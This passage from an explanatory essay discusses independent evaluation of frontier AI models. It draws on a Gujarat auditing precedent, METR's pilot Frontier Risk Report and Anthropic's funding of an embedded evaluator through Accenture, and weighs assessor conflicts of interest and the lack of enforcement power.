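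Assessors who understand the most advanced models and know nobody at the companies that build them would be hard to find. Having someone else repeat part of their work would help, as it did in Gujarat. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Assessors can also disclose what they had to leave out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no company had redacted information important to the report's conclusions.

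Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic pays its own evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic admits that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

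Paying assessors from a central pool would stop a company from rewarding a lenient assessor with a higher fee, but the company could still choose a lenient one unless somebody else made the appointments. Assessors can make a fault more likely to come to light, but they cannot fine a company or block a release, so the penalty has to come from customers, investors, courts or regulators. In Gujarat, the auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity.
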